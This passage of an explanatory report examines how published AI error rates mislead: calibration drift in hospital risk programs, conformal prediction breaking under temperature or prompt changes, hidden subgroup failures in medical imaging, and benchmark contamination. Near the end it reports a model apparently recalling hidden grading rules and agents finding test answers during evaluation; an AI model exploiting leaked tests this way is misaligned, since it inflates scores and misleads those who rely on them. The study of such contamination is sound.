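| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| B | Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| C | Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| D | Bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7–30 days |

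In Systems A and B, the slope fell clearly during the first six months, while ranking accuracy hardly moved. A hospital that tracked only ranking accuracy would have noticed the problem late. System D fits this pattern less well, because it lost 0.03 in ranking accuracy in those six months, when the confidence interval for its slope still included 1. The two measures have different scales, so a fall of 0.13 in slope and 0.01 in ranking accuracy does not by itself show that calibration suffered more. By the later period, System A had lost 0.04 of its original 0.32 advantage over guessing in ranking accuracy, or one eighth.

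System A's intercept went from 0.02 to −0.18 to −0.36. What that did to a stated risk depends on how the intercept was fitted, which Kopanitsa does not specify. Some researchers fit slope and intercept together, as in *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026). On that reading, a stated 80% meant about 81% before deployment, 74% in the first six months and 65% later. Other researchers hold the slope at 1 when they estimate the intercept, a version set out in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*. A stated 80% would then have meant less still in the later period, perhaps 55%. (That figure is a rough calculation, which assumes that the log-odds follow a bell curve and that 9% of patients went to intensive care.)

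The program's stated risk matches the actual risk at about 22%. Below that level the stated risk is too low, so patients given a 5% risk actually have a risk of about 8%. A ward team is least likely to look again at patients with low scores.

Kopanitsa then checked which other changes accompanied the falling slopes. On a standardised scale where zero means no relation, the association with missing inputs ranged from −0.42 in System A to −0.21 in System D. Late-arriving data was also associated with the decline in three of the four systems. Associations with changes in patients' demographics were between −0.06 and −0.03, none distinguishable from zero. In Systems A and B, the inputs that increasingly went missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and parts of the clinical notes. The programs therefore had less information about patients who may have been much the same as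 before.

These associations come from four systems and don't prove that missing inputs caused the decline. They are useful because a hospital can count missing inputs immediately but must wait days or weeks for outcomes. A rising count is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure how wrong the stated risks have become.

Outcomes can also be misleading once staff act on the predictions. System A puts patients with high scores on a list that the ward team reviews. Suppose 100 patients each have a stated risk of 80%, and 80 of them would go to intensive care if nobody intervened. The team treats them early, and 15 of the 80 avoid the transfer. The records then show 65 transfers, so System A looks overconfident even though its predictions were right. Kopanitsa mentions this kind of feedback but did not model it, so part of System A's decline could have come from the system helping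 patients.

The study covers one organisation, and Kopanitsa anonymised the systems, so outsiders cannot examine the same products elsewhere. It excluded systems that were retrained or adjusted during the period, so its results describe what happened when nobody intervened. Kopanitsa warns against treating the size of the declines as universal.

### Moving to a second site

A model can rank patients about as well at a new hospital and still predict the wrong risks. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a model to predict which patients with thyroid cancer would stop responding to radioactive iodine. Its ranking accuracy was 0.896 at the hospital where they developed it and 0.892 at another. At the second hospital, the calibration slope was only 0.304, and the model predicted about 29 cases when there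 were 18. The slope is very uncertain with so few cases, but the overprediction is clear.

Stated probabilities can also be too low. *Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival in Chiayi City* (2026) tested a score in Taiwan for people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital. The slope was a respectable 0.90, but the intercept, measured on its own, was +0.71. With that intercept, a stated 20% chance of regaining a heartbeat would mean an actual chance of about 34%. In both studies, local staff could keep the ranking and correct the probabilities.

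That remedy was not enough for a program that grades photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, which Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026) tested in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*. On new photographs from the collection it had learned from, the program caught 127 of the 137 images that warranted referral, a sensitivity of 92.7%. On a second collection of 1,744 photographs, it caught 160 of 457, or 35.0%. Its specificity rose slightly, from 93.9% to 96.6%, because it called almost everything in the second collection healthy.

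The 35.0% result came from the best of four training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The average was 27.7% and the worst was 16.0%. All four had scored almost the same on the home collection, so a buyer could not have used the home results to choose between them.

Poor calibration caused part of the failure. The best cut-off for a referral was a stated probability of 0.187 on the home photographs and 0.007 on those from the second collection. When the researchers used labels from the second collection to reset the cut-off, sensitivity rose to 67.6%, but specificity fell to 77.7%. The overall error rate rose from about 20% to 25%, though a screening service would probably prefer the reset version because it misses half as many patients. No cut-off could have restored the original performance, because ranking accuracy had dropped from 0.984 to 0.795.

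This was a small research model, and a stronger one in an earlier study lost less performance on the same pair of collections. The graders of the two collections may also have applied different standards. Still, sensitivity on the second collection fell sharply, to 21.9%, when the researchers skipped a contrast-enhancement step, an ordinary slip in preparation.

### A guarantee of 90%

Conformal prediction uses confidence scores, even badly calibrated ones, to build a list of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the correct one with a chosen probability, say 90%.

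For a multiple-choice test, the method starts with 99 questions whose answers are known. Each question's score is one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so a high score means the model was badly wrong. The 90th-lowest score sets the cutoff. If it is 0.85, the list for each new question includes every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

If the new question is of the same kind as the other 99, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the correct answer is on the list. This holds even for a poor model, though its lists will be longer. But the old and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the probability of any sequence of scores.

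This condition can break when the cases change, or when the operator changes how the model runs. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied two settings that operators often change. One is the number format, which operators can make less precise to save memory. The other is temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible answers.

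Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model assigns three answers probabilities of 60%, 24% and 16%. At the lower temperature, these become 81%, 13% and 6%. With the 15% cut-off, the list shrinks from three answers to one, although the model has no new information about the question. The top answer stays the same, so a test of accuracy would not detect the change.

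The researchers tested eight small language models with three number formats and four temperatures. They ran each model in a four-bit format at a temperature of 0.5 and set the cut-off under each of the 12 combinations in turn. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, the lists contained the correct answer 90.2% of the time when the cut-off was set under the same settings the model ran with, and 63.9% of the time on average when it was not. Under each model's worst mismatch, the average across the eight models was 50.8%. The questions and the trained models were the same throughout.

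Other tests showed smaller losses. Average coverage under mismatched settings was 82.7% on questions about everyday knowledge, and it stayed within a few points of the target on a set of phone commands. The temperatures tested also went as high as 2, four times the one in use, and an operator would be unlikely to overlook a change that large. Anyone who controls the settings can avoid the problem by choosing the cut-off under the same settings, but a customer can't do this if the supplier changes them unannounced. Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried the cautious option of using the most permissive of the 12 cut-offs. This restored the promised coverage almost everywhere but made the lists longer.

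Rewording the instructions can have a similar effect. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) used a related method in which a model declines to answer when it isn't confident enough. They aimed for at most 10% of the answers it gave to be wrong, and with the original prompt, 7.3% were. When they kept the same confidence cut-off but asked the model to write out its reasoning, 20.3% of its answers to school science questions were wrong. A prompt in formal academic language raised the error rate only to 7.8%. It would have been hard to predict which rewording would cause more errors.

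Salem and colleagues then used labelled questions under the reasoning prompt to set a new cut-off, and the share of wrong answers fell to 6.7%. The model also answered fewer questions, 36% instead of 67%. These figures come from one model with four billion parameters.

### What a few hundred labels can repair

The reasoning-prompt result supports the idea that people can respond to all these failures by recalibrating the program. For stated risks, they can collect new outcomes, estimate a and b, and convert every future prediction with the same formula. System A's 80% would then appear as 65%. As long as b is positive, the conversion leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, so it can't repair a lost ranking. This is why the eye-disease program remained so far below its old performance.

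Salem and colleagues also measured how many labels a new setting requires. They moved a model from MMLU-Pro to the school science questions and gave the method different numbers of labelled examples from the new set. With 25 examples, the method could not certify any cut-off and the model answered nothing. The model answered 28% of the questions with 50 examples, 56% with 100, and 70% with 500, which is about as many as without the move.

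The failure at 25 answers follows from the arithmetic. Even if a model gets all n answers right, its true error rate could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at the 95% confidence level the researchers used. For 25 answers that is 11.3%, above the 10% budget. Meeting the budget requires at least 29 answers, all correct.

Estimating a slope takes more data when the outcome is rare. The formulas in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* give rough margins of error for a program like System A, with 9% of patients going to intensive care. With outcomes for 400 patients, the margin on the slope would be about ±0.27, barely small enough to tell 0.71 from 1. With 1,000 patients, it would be about ±0.17.

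A large hospital can easily collect this many cases. System C made 4,000 to 5,000 predictions a month, so it covered 1,000 cases in about a week. The hospital then has to wait two to eight weeks for confirmed diagnoses. This delay matters little when drift is as slow as System C's, whose slope fell by 0.09 in its first six months. But after a sudden change, such as a new set of diagnosis codes, doctors would see wrong risk estimates for the whole wait.

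Recalibration is therefore a strong point in favour of programs, provided the organisation keeps collecting outcomes and someone has the job of using them. Nobody recalibrated Kopanitsa's four systems during the study period.

### Training models to be less sure

Developers can also try to make stated confidence more reliable when conditions change. Finlay and colleagues trained language models to state their confidence twice on mathematics problems, once before reasoning and once after answering. They rewarded the first statement for matching how often the model solved that problem over several attempts, and the second for matching whether the particular answer was right.

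They then tested the models on subjects outside the training data. On difficult science questions, the larger model's ECE was 0.025, compared with 0.090 for the best competing method and 0.248 before any calibration training. On general-knowledge questions, its ECE was 0.111, slightly better than the best competitor's 0.119. SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, was much harder, and the larger model got only 5% right. The training cut its ECE on that set from 0.887 to 0.399, a bigger drop than on the other two sets. The result was slightly worse than the best competitor's, and stated confidence still missed actual accuracy by about 40 percentage points on average.

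Image classifiers have improved as well. In tests on corrupted photographs, the training method in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) led to lower expected calibration error (ECE) than most alternatives at every level of severity.

Some new methods need no labels from the new setting. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that adjusts itself during use when the incoming questions change. This cut expected calibration error (ECE) by 56% to 78% across four small models and four subject areas. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) presents a method in which a model answers each practice question twice and a separate predictor is trained to estimate how often the answers agree. When the practice questions came from a different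 language or subject than the test, the method's average ECE was 0.110, against 0.175 for the model's raw probabilities. The gain was much smaller in mathematics (0.095 against 0.101).

As the theorem about unlabelled records implies, such methods depend on an assumption, in this case that a model's answers are usually right when they are consistent. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be consistently wrong. Their method's mathematical guarantee covers agreement between answers, not correctness, and it no longer holds when the questions change.

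### How well professionals know what they know

Professionals rarely attach a percentage to a judgment, but researchers can ask them how sure they are and compare their answers with the correct ones. In the medical studies covered here, confidence gives some indication of accuracy. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* (2025), dermatologists judged facial lesions, and between 76% and 80% of the diagnoses they were highly confident about were correct in every experience group.

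Confidence is a worse guide to accuracy on difficult cases. Medical interns in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* diagnosed 65% of easy cases correctly and 40% of difficult ones, but their average confidence rating fell only from 6.34 to 5.41. Differences in confidence accounted for 18% of the variation in accuracy on easy cases and 2% on difficult ones. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* cites an earlier study by Meyer and co-authors, which found that doctors' overconfidence grew as cases became harder.

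*Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* (2025) reports the same weakness in dentists and dental students. Across seven cases, the share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 70%, while average confidence stayed between 6.1 and 7.2 out of 10. The case that most participants got wrong didn't have the lowest confidence. Confidence therefore barely responded to large differences in difficulty. These figures can't give a proper ECE, because a rating of 6 out of 10 is not the same as a stated 60% chance.

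Such errors affect patients. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* describes how overconfident doctors may order fewer tests and stop considering alternatives too early, while underconfident doctors may order unnecessary tests.

Language models have a similar fault. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that they were most overconfident on difficult tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 leading models and compared them with one human tester. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Two models did better than the human tester, and several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its confidence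 accordingly. One tester is weak evidence about people in general, and results on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to professional work.

The medical studies vary the difficulty of the cases, not the workplace, so they are only indirect evidence about a nurse who moves to another hospital. If unfamiliar patients affect her as difficult cases affected the interns, her confidence will fall, but not enough to match her loss of accuracy. This gives some support to the idea that people grow cautious when conditions change, but it also suggests that their caution offers limited protection.

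The hospital could correct her stated confidence with the same formula it uses for the program if she gave a percentage for each patient and the outcomes became known. Collecting enough of her judgments would take longer than it would for the program. Teaching her to judge her own certainty better is more common. Among the interns, feedback that included information about the case raised the share of variation in accuracy explained by confidence from 6% to 22% on easy cases, but that share stayed at 1% on difficult cases.

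## Failures in subgroups that an average conceals

Error rates and calibration figures are averages over many kinds of case. Suppose one patient in fifty has a rare condition, and a program is wrong for 40% of these patients and 2% of the others. Its overall error rate is about 2.8%, but patients with the rare condition face about 14 times that risk. If the test data don't record who has the condition, testers can't calculate the two rates separately, and these patients are a hidden subgroup.

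### A detector that did best on treated patients

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) is the founding study of this problem in medicine. It points out that medical labels are coarse. "Lung cancer", for instance, covers tumours that differ in density and position, and a program may identify some much better than others.

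One program they examined was a neural network that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It came from work on a public collection of 112,120 images, labelled for 14 conditions but not for treatment. Doctors usually treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The team then labelled the test images for drains and recalculated the results.

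| Collapsed lungs in the test set | Share | Ranking accuracy (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 |

The overall figure closely matched the published result for a similar network, so it did not reveal the problem. The network did worst on the patients who most needed it, those with untreated collapsed lungs, which can kill. Treated ones are usually harmless. An emergency department that X-rays people on arrival would see mostly untreated cases, so it should expect a figure nearer 0.77 than 0.87.

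The three figures are slightly inconsistent, probably because the comparison images or the labels differed. If the researchers had compared every collapsed lung with the same set of other images, the overall AUROC would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. Despite this inconsistency, the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is easily large enough to matter.

Cues like the drain can account for nearly all of a program's apparent skill. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), a network detected hip fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. The researchers then tested it on a set that balanced fracture risk across patient traits and hospital details, such as the scanner used and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. The network scored 0.52, no better than guessing.

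### Thirty-eight subtle fractures

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested a much stronger program, which detected hip fractures at an Adelaide hospital with an AUROC of 0.994. It caught 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist classed as subtle.

Subtle fractures made up 6% of the total, so the program must have missed about 1.4% of the others. If half of all fractures were subtle, as might happen at a hospital that receives difficult cases from elsewhere, the miss rate would triple with no change in the program:

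Adelaide: 0.06 × 10% + 0.94 × 1.4% = 1.9%

Half subtle: 0.50 × 10% + 0.50 × 1.4% = 5.7%

The projection is rough because 38 cases is a small sample. The 95% interval for the program's sensitivity to subtle fractures runs from about 76% to 96%, so the projected miss rate could be anywhere from 3% to 13%. To estimate that sensitivity to within three percentage points, testers would need about 384 subtle fractures. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the total, so testers would have to collect some 6,500 fractures, ten times as many as the study had.

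### More groups than cases

Subtlety is only one attribute. Five yes-or-no attributes, such as sex or the presence of metal implants, define 32 combinations. If the 643 fractures were spread evenly, each combination would have about 20. Ten attributes define 1,024 combinations, which is more than the number of fractures. Getting 384 fractures in each would take a test set of about 393,000 fractures, and a larger one if some combinations were rare.

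CheXpert Plus, one of the most fully annotated collections of chest X-rays, has more than 80 annotated factors for over 200,000 images. If each factor had only two possible values, there would be about a trillion trillion combinations. Most would never occur, but nobody knows in advance which of the rest matter.

Searching through many groups also produces false alarms. If a tester compares 15 groups with the rest at the usual 5% level and the program treats them all alike, there is a 54% chance that at least one will look different by luck, assuming the comparisons are independent. The tester can demand stronger evidence for each group, but that makes real failures in small groups even harder to establish. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Versus Musculoskeletal Radiologists*, 29 patients had a fracture around a particular joint line in the middle of the foot. The radiologists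 found 24 of the fractures and the program found 18. That gap of 21 percentage points would matter to patients, but it was not statistically significant even without correction for multiple comparisons.

### Labelling, reviewing errors and clustering

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find weak subgroups. In the hip study they used one of these, fuller labelling. Specialists decide beforehand which subgroups matter and mark every test case accordingly. This misses any subgroup the specialists didn't think of, and a new treatment can outdate their list. The labels can also be unreliable. In *Screening mammography*, a study of 54,808 women, two radiologists each gave the lowest breast-density code to about a third of the examinations. Both gave it to 28% of examinations, and only one gave it to another 13% or so.

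In error review, the method that uncovered the chest drains, a reviewer looks for something the program's mistakes have in common. This needs far less labelling, but it depends on what the reviewer happens to notice, and a dangerous subgroup with only three or four cases in the test set may never form a visible pattern.

With clustering, a computer groups images for which the network computes similar internal features, then compares the groups' error rates. A simple version worked well on the collapsed-lung images. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in a low-error cluster and 17% of those in a high-error one, so a reviewer comparing the two would probably have noticed the drains. The method failed on a collection of bone and joint X-rays. The network's AUROC was 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease, but each type of image was about equally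 common in both clusters. Clustering can't find a subgroup if the network's internal features don't separate its images from the others.

Faulty reference labels can also complicate the search for these failures, as the low figure for joint disease shows. A radiologist who checked the collection's original labels found that only 60% of the joint-disease cases had been marked abnormal. Some of the network's apparent mistakes may therefore have been correct answers.

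### What newer discovery methods find

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues trained one network to detect an enlarged heart on the CheXpert Plus X-rays and another to detect malignant skin lesions. They then clustered the test images into 15 groups, using both the network's predictions and a description of each image from a separate, general-purpose model. The clustering needs no labels, although measuring each group's error rate does.

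In one group of 721 harmless and 17 malignant skin lesions, the network classified only 5% correctly. It must have called roughly 95% or more of the harmless lesions malignant. Splitting the lesions by recorded traits, such as the patient's sex or the lesion's colour, had not revealed this failure.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) later analyzed the X-rays more fully. Overall, the network classified 87% of 22,281 test images correctly and detected 47% of the enlarged hearts.

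| | Groups from recorded traits | Groups from clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% to 95% | 61% to 92% |
| Sensitivity | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |

Part of this contrast comes from the method. The clustering uses the network's own scores, so it tends to group high-scoring images together. The fixed cut-off then labels nearly all of them as ill, which makes sensitivity high and specificity low. In the group with 61% accuracy, the network labelled almost every patient as having an enlarged heart, and about 61% of them did. If it had given these patients an average probability of about 61%, it would have been well calibrated and the cases merely hard to decide. Bissoto and colleagues describe its confidence in this group as inflated, which would be a real fault, but accuracy alone can't confirm that. This was also the only group whose ranking accuracy differed significantly from that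 of the other patients.

Other groups look more useful to a hospital. In one made up mostly of heavier men, the network caught only about 10% of enlarged hearts, give or take 10 points. The researchers suggest sending such patients to a specialist instead of relying on the network. But they could not explain every group. Two groups with similar recorded traits differed by 24 points in sensitivity, and another weak group had no strong link to any trait in the data.

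*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPRA, a method that aims to produce groups that people can interpret. CAPRA estimates traits such as age or image quality from the image itself and calibrates those estimates with a small set of cases whose traits were recorded. Hospitals often lack these records, but on eye photographs most of the benefit came from having them for only 2% to 5% of cases.

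The researchers tested CAPRA on eye, skin and chest images by adding it to five training methods meant to protect groups with low accuracy. Accuracy in the worst group rose in 14 of the 15 combinations. With the best method for skin lesions, it rose from 39.1% to 49.4%, so the program was still wrong in about half of that group's cases. The exception was on chest X-rays, where adding CAPRA to one strong method lowered worst-group accuracy from 77.7% to 74.5%. CAPRA can examine only the traits that its developers choose, and the worst-group figures leave out groups below a minimum size, so they could miss a rare and dangerous failure.

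Grouping cases into clusters by appearance is one way to try to avoid the rapid growth in the number of combinations. *Fairness Beyond Demographics* (Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that if each demographic group consists of whole clusters, no group can have a higher average loss than the worst cluster. The paper's own data don't meet that condition, since every cluster of skin images contained both men and women, with the share of men ranging from 39% to 70%. Training on clusters still helped, and with the best method the average gap in AUROC between demographic groups fell from 0.082 to 0.067. This is encouraging, but the proof doesn't guarantee a similar improvement on other data.

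### Audits of systems in use

Few buyers of medical software get figures for subgroups. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of devices approved by the FDA, the American regulator, in which age groups were reported on for fewer than 19% of devices and race or ethnicity for fewer than 4%.

Some hospitals have started to check the accuracy of AI programs themselves. In *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026) audited a program sold by Aidoc to detect blood clots in the lungs. It had run on every eligible scan at 17 sites of one American health system from 2023 to 2025. In 30,678 scans, it caught 86.8% of the clots, compared with 94.9% in the 499 cases submitted to the FDA.

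| Type of clot | Share the program caught |
|---|---|
| Saddle (across the main fork of the lung artery) | 99.3% |
| Main or lobar arteries | 91.2% |
| Segmental arteries | 82.3% |
| Subsegmental arteries (the smallest) | 72.9% |
| Acute | 89.7% |
| Non-acute | 65.3% |

Sensitivity varied much less by sex, race and age, from about 84% to 89%. An audit limited to those traits would have missed the program's main weakness. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* reports a similar pattern for mammograms. Distorted breast tissue raised the risk that a network would miss an abnormality, while race had no significant effect on that risk.

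The FDA summary for the clot detector did not break its cases down by type of clot, so a hospital could not have recalculated the 94.9% for its own mix of patients. Mansuri and colleagues could not confirm that the hospitals ran the same version. The true sensitivity may be lower than their figure, because radiologists saw the program's answer before writing the reports that served as the reference standard. The audit also left out a fifth of the original scans because of poor image quality, and the program could well do poorly on those patients too. Even in this large sample, combining traits soon left few cases. Outpatients under 40 had only 18 clots, of which the program caught 94.4%.

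A failure in a subgroup can also stay hidden because nobody looks for it. British police have used face-recognition software to search custody photographs since 2013, and now do so about 25,000 times a month, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of independent tests. The Home Office commissioned the tests only in 2023. At the setting the police used, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches for someone in the collection. But in some circumstances it was also more likely to return innocent people from certain demographic groups.

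The difference is clearest at a lower setting. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes false-positive rates of 0.04% for White people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women, so the 5.5% average was well above the rate for men and well below the rate for women. Race and sex are among the first traits an auditor would check.

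Biases found in testing are not always corrected. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully pressed to keep using a facial recognition system despite its known bias, because a more accurate version gave them fewer possible suspects. The data-protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had only just learned of the problem. The Home Office has since bought another algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant demographic differences.

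### Clinicians' error rates by subgroup

Researchers know something about where doctors fail, but mostly for groups of doctors and broad types of case. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites rates of clinically significant error from 2% to 20%, depending on the type of examination. In *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs*, sensitivity for fractures was 97% in the pelvis and 78% in the foot.

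People also have trouble with subtle hip fractures. *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures* covers 197 fractures in which the bone had not shifted. Radiologists missed 15 and were unsure about 22, while a program missed 2 and gave uncertain results for 6. This program did better than the radiologists on a type of case that the Adelaide program handled poorly.

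The subgroups in which doctors make more errors depend on the cases they have seen before, much as they do for programs. According to *Look how far we have come*, radiologists from low-income countries who read standard test sets missed 55% to 75% of cancers that appeared as small star-shaped masses or distorted tissue. Radiologists from high-income countries had more trouble with other types, such as well-defined masses, of which they missed about a third. One likely reason is that many patients in low-income countries see a doctor only once their cancer is advanced, so radiologists there see few small tumours.

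The best comparison tests people and a program on the same subgroups. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, gave 666 chest X-rays to a model and to three radiologists. The model matched or beat the radiologists overall, but its miss rates differed more than theirs did between men and women, old and young, and Black and White patients. The direction of the result is credible, but the reported p-values, as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶, are far smaller than 666 images could plausibly support, perhaps because the researchers treated 1,000 resamplings of the data as separate observations.

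An average over doctors also conceals differences between individuals. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, about 30 of which showed cancer. They caught 84% of the cancers on average, but individuals ranged from 63% to 97%. Chance alone would put most readers between about 71% and 97%, so at least the lowest scores probably reflect real differences. Dividing the cancers into five types would leave each reader with about six of each type, far too few to show which type a particular doctor tends to miss. Error rates by subgroup are therefore unknown for almost any individual clinician.

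### Going back to the stored cases

A defender of deferring to machines can accept all this and reply that testers can still uncover a program's failures in a hidden subgroup. Once someone suspects that chest drains matter, testers can label the old images for drains, rerun the same network on them and have an answer within days. They can also collect 400 new images without drains and test the network on those. Nobody can recreate a nurse's judgments from three years ago, because she has learned and forgotten things since.

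This advantage is real but smaller than it seems. If a hospital has kept a person's decisions, the files and the outcomes, researchers can sort those decisions by a new attribute without asking the person anything. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* did something close to this with stored mammograms. Calcium deposits made up 27% of the lesions in cancers that people had missed and 18% of those in cancers that a program had missed. The method can't supply judgments on cases the person never saw, and it fails where nobody recorded what the person was looking at, as with most of what a triage nurse notices. To check the program, the hospital must also have kept records, including the images, the correct answers and the version of the software that was running at the time.

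The program's larger advantage is that many hospitals can pool their cases. If a nurse sees 3,000 patients a year and 1% belong to some subgroup, she sees 30 of them. A hundred hospitals that each used the same software on 3,000 patients a year would together see 3,000 patients from the subgroup, enough for a good estimate of the software's average error rate in it. But that average may hide differences between hospitals. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) measures how exposed a group of patients is to disagreement between equally good models. The measure ranged from 0.032 to 0.394 across 145 hospitals, so the paper recommends repeating the audit at every site.

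## What leaked and faulty benchmarks do to published error rates

A hospital that runs a program on its own stored X-rays can be fairly sure that the program was not trained on them. Buyers of large language models rely more on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an answer key that developers use to compare their models. Many benchmarks are public, and the models are trained on large amounts of public text. If a model was trained on the test questions or answers, or can look them up, its score partly reflects recall. This problem, called contamination, makes the published error rate too low. Faulty answer keys can make it too high or too low.

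### How the answers reach a model

A model can pick up test answers from the web text it was first trained on, from the later tuning that turns it into an assistant, or from files and web pages it opens during the test.

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret prevents only the most direct kind of leak. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) point out in *Benchmark Contamination* that a model may also have trained on the documents the examiners used to write the questions, a report of the event that settled an answer, or thousands of exercises built on the same pattern. For example, if examiners write a private test of clinical genetics from published case reports, a model trained on those reports can recall which gene caused the disease, even though nobody leaked a question.

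Signs of leaks in later tuning are newer. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a task in which the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro had to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. The instructions gave no ranges for the voices, but when researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it named all four ranges that the hidden grading program checked. Harmony textbooks could explain some of that, but the model also stated apparent hidden grading rules while solving nine of 63 tasks. Its predecessor did so on one.

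Agents, models that run commands and search the web by themselves, can also find answers during the test. NIST, the American standards institute, calls this solution contamination when the agent uses information it would not have in the real setting, such as somebody else's fix for a bug that nobody would have fixed yet.

Outsiders usually can't see a commercial model's training data, so they can't check it for leaked test questions. They can try to make the model recite a question, but Angulo and colleagues note that a failure to recite it doesn't prove the model never saw it. Developers can search their own training data for exact copies. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, warn that such a search may miss paraphrases, online discussions of the answers, and text that another model wrote after seeing the test.

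Song and colleagues also checked indirectly for leaked questions. They had copies of a model delete parts of 100 exam questions, reword the rest and add irrelevant material, then gave the combined results to another copy to answer. Several models sometimes scored higher this way than with a faithful version, which the researchers take as a sign that scattered cues had triggered recall of the test. But with only 100 questions, differences of several points can arise by chance, and several rewordings might help even a model that had never seen the question.

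### The arithmetic of a leaked test

Suppose a model scores 80% on a 100-question test, and 30 of the questions had leaked. If the model answered all 30 correctly, it got 50 of the other 70 right. Its error rate on those 70 is 20/70, or about 29%, compared with 20% on the whole test.

Since all the mistakes fall on the questions that did not leak, the general formula is short:

error rate on the rest = published error rate / (1 − share leaked)

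| Published error rate | 10% leaked | 30% leaked | 50% leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 29% | 40% |
| 5% | 5.6% | 7.1% | 10% |

The result is a fair estimate of the error rate on new questions only if the leaked questions were as hard as the others. The model may also fail to recall some leaked answers. If it had answered 90% of the leaked questions correctly, its error rate on the rest would be about 24%. A buyer can't make this correction without knowing what share of the questions leaked, and outsiders can't get that number.

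### SWE-bench Verified

In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Each task is a problem that programmers have already fixed in one of 12 public software projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the old code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests taken from the original human fix. AI developers soon quoted their scores on it whenever they released a model.

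OpenAI stopped reporting its SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the tasks, mostly tests that could reject correct work. In one task, the hidden tests call a function named "get_annotation". The task description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses a different one fails. Other tests check for features that the description leaves out.

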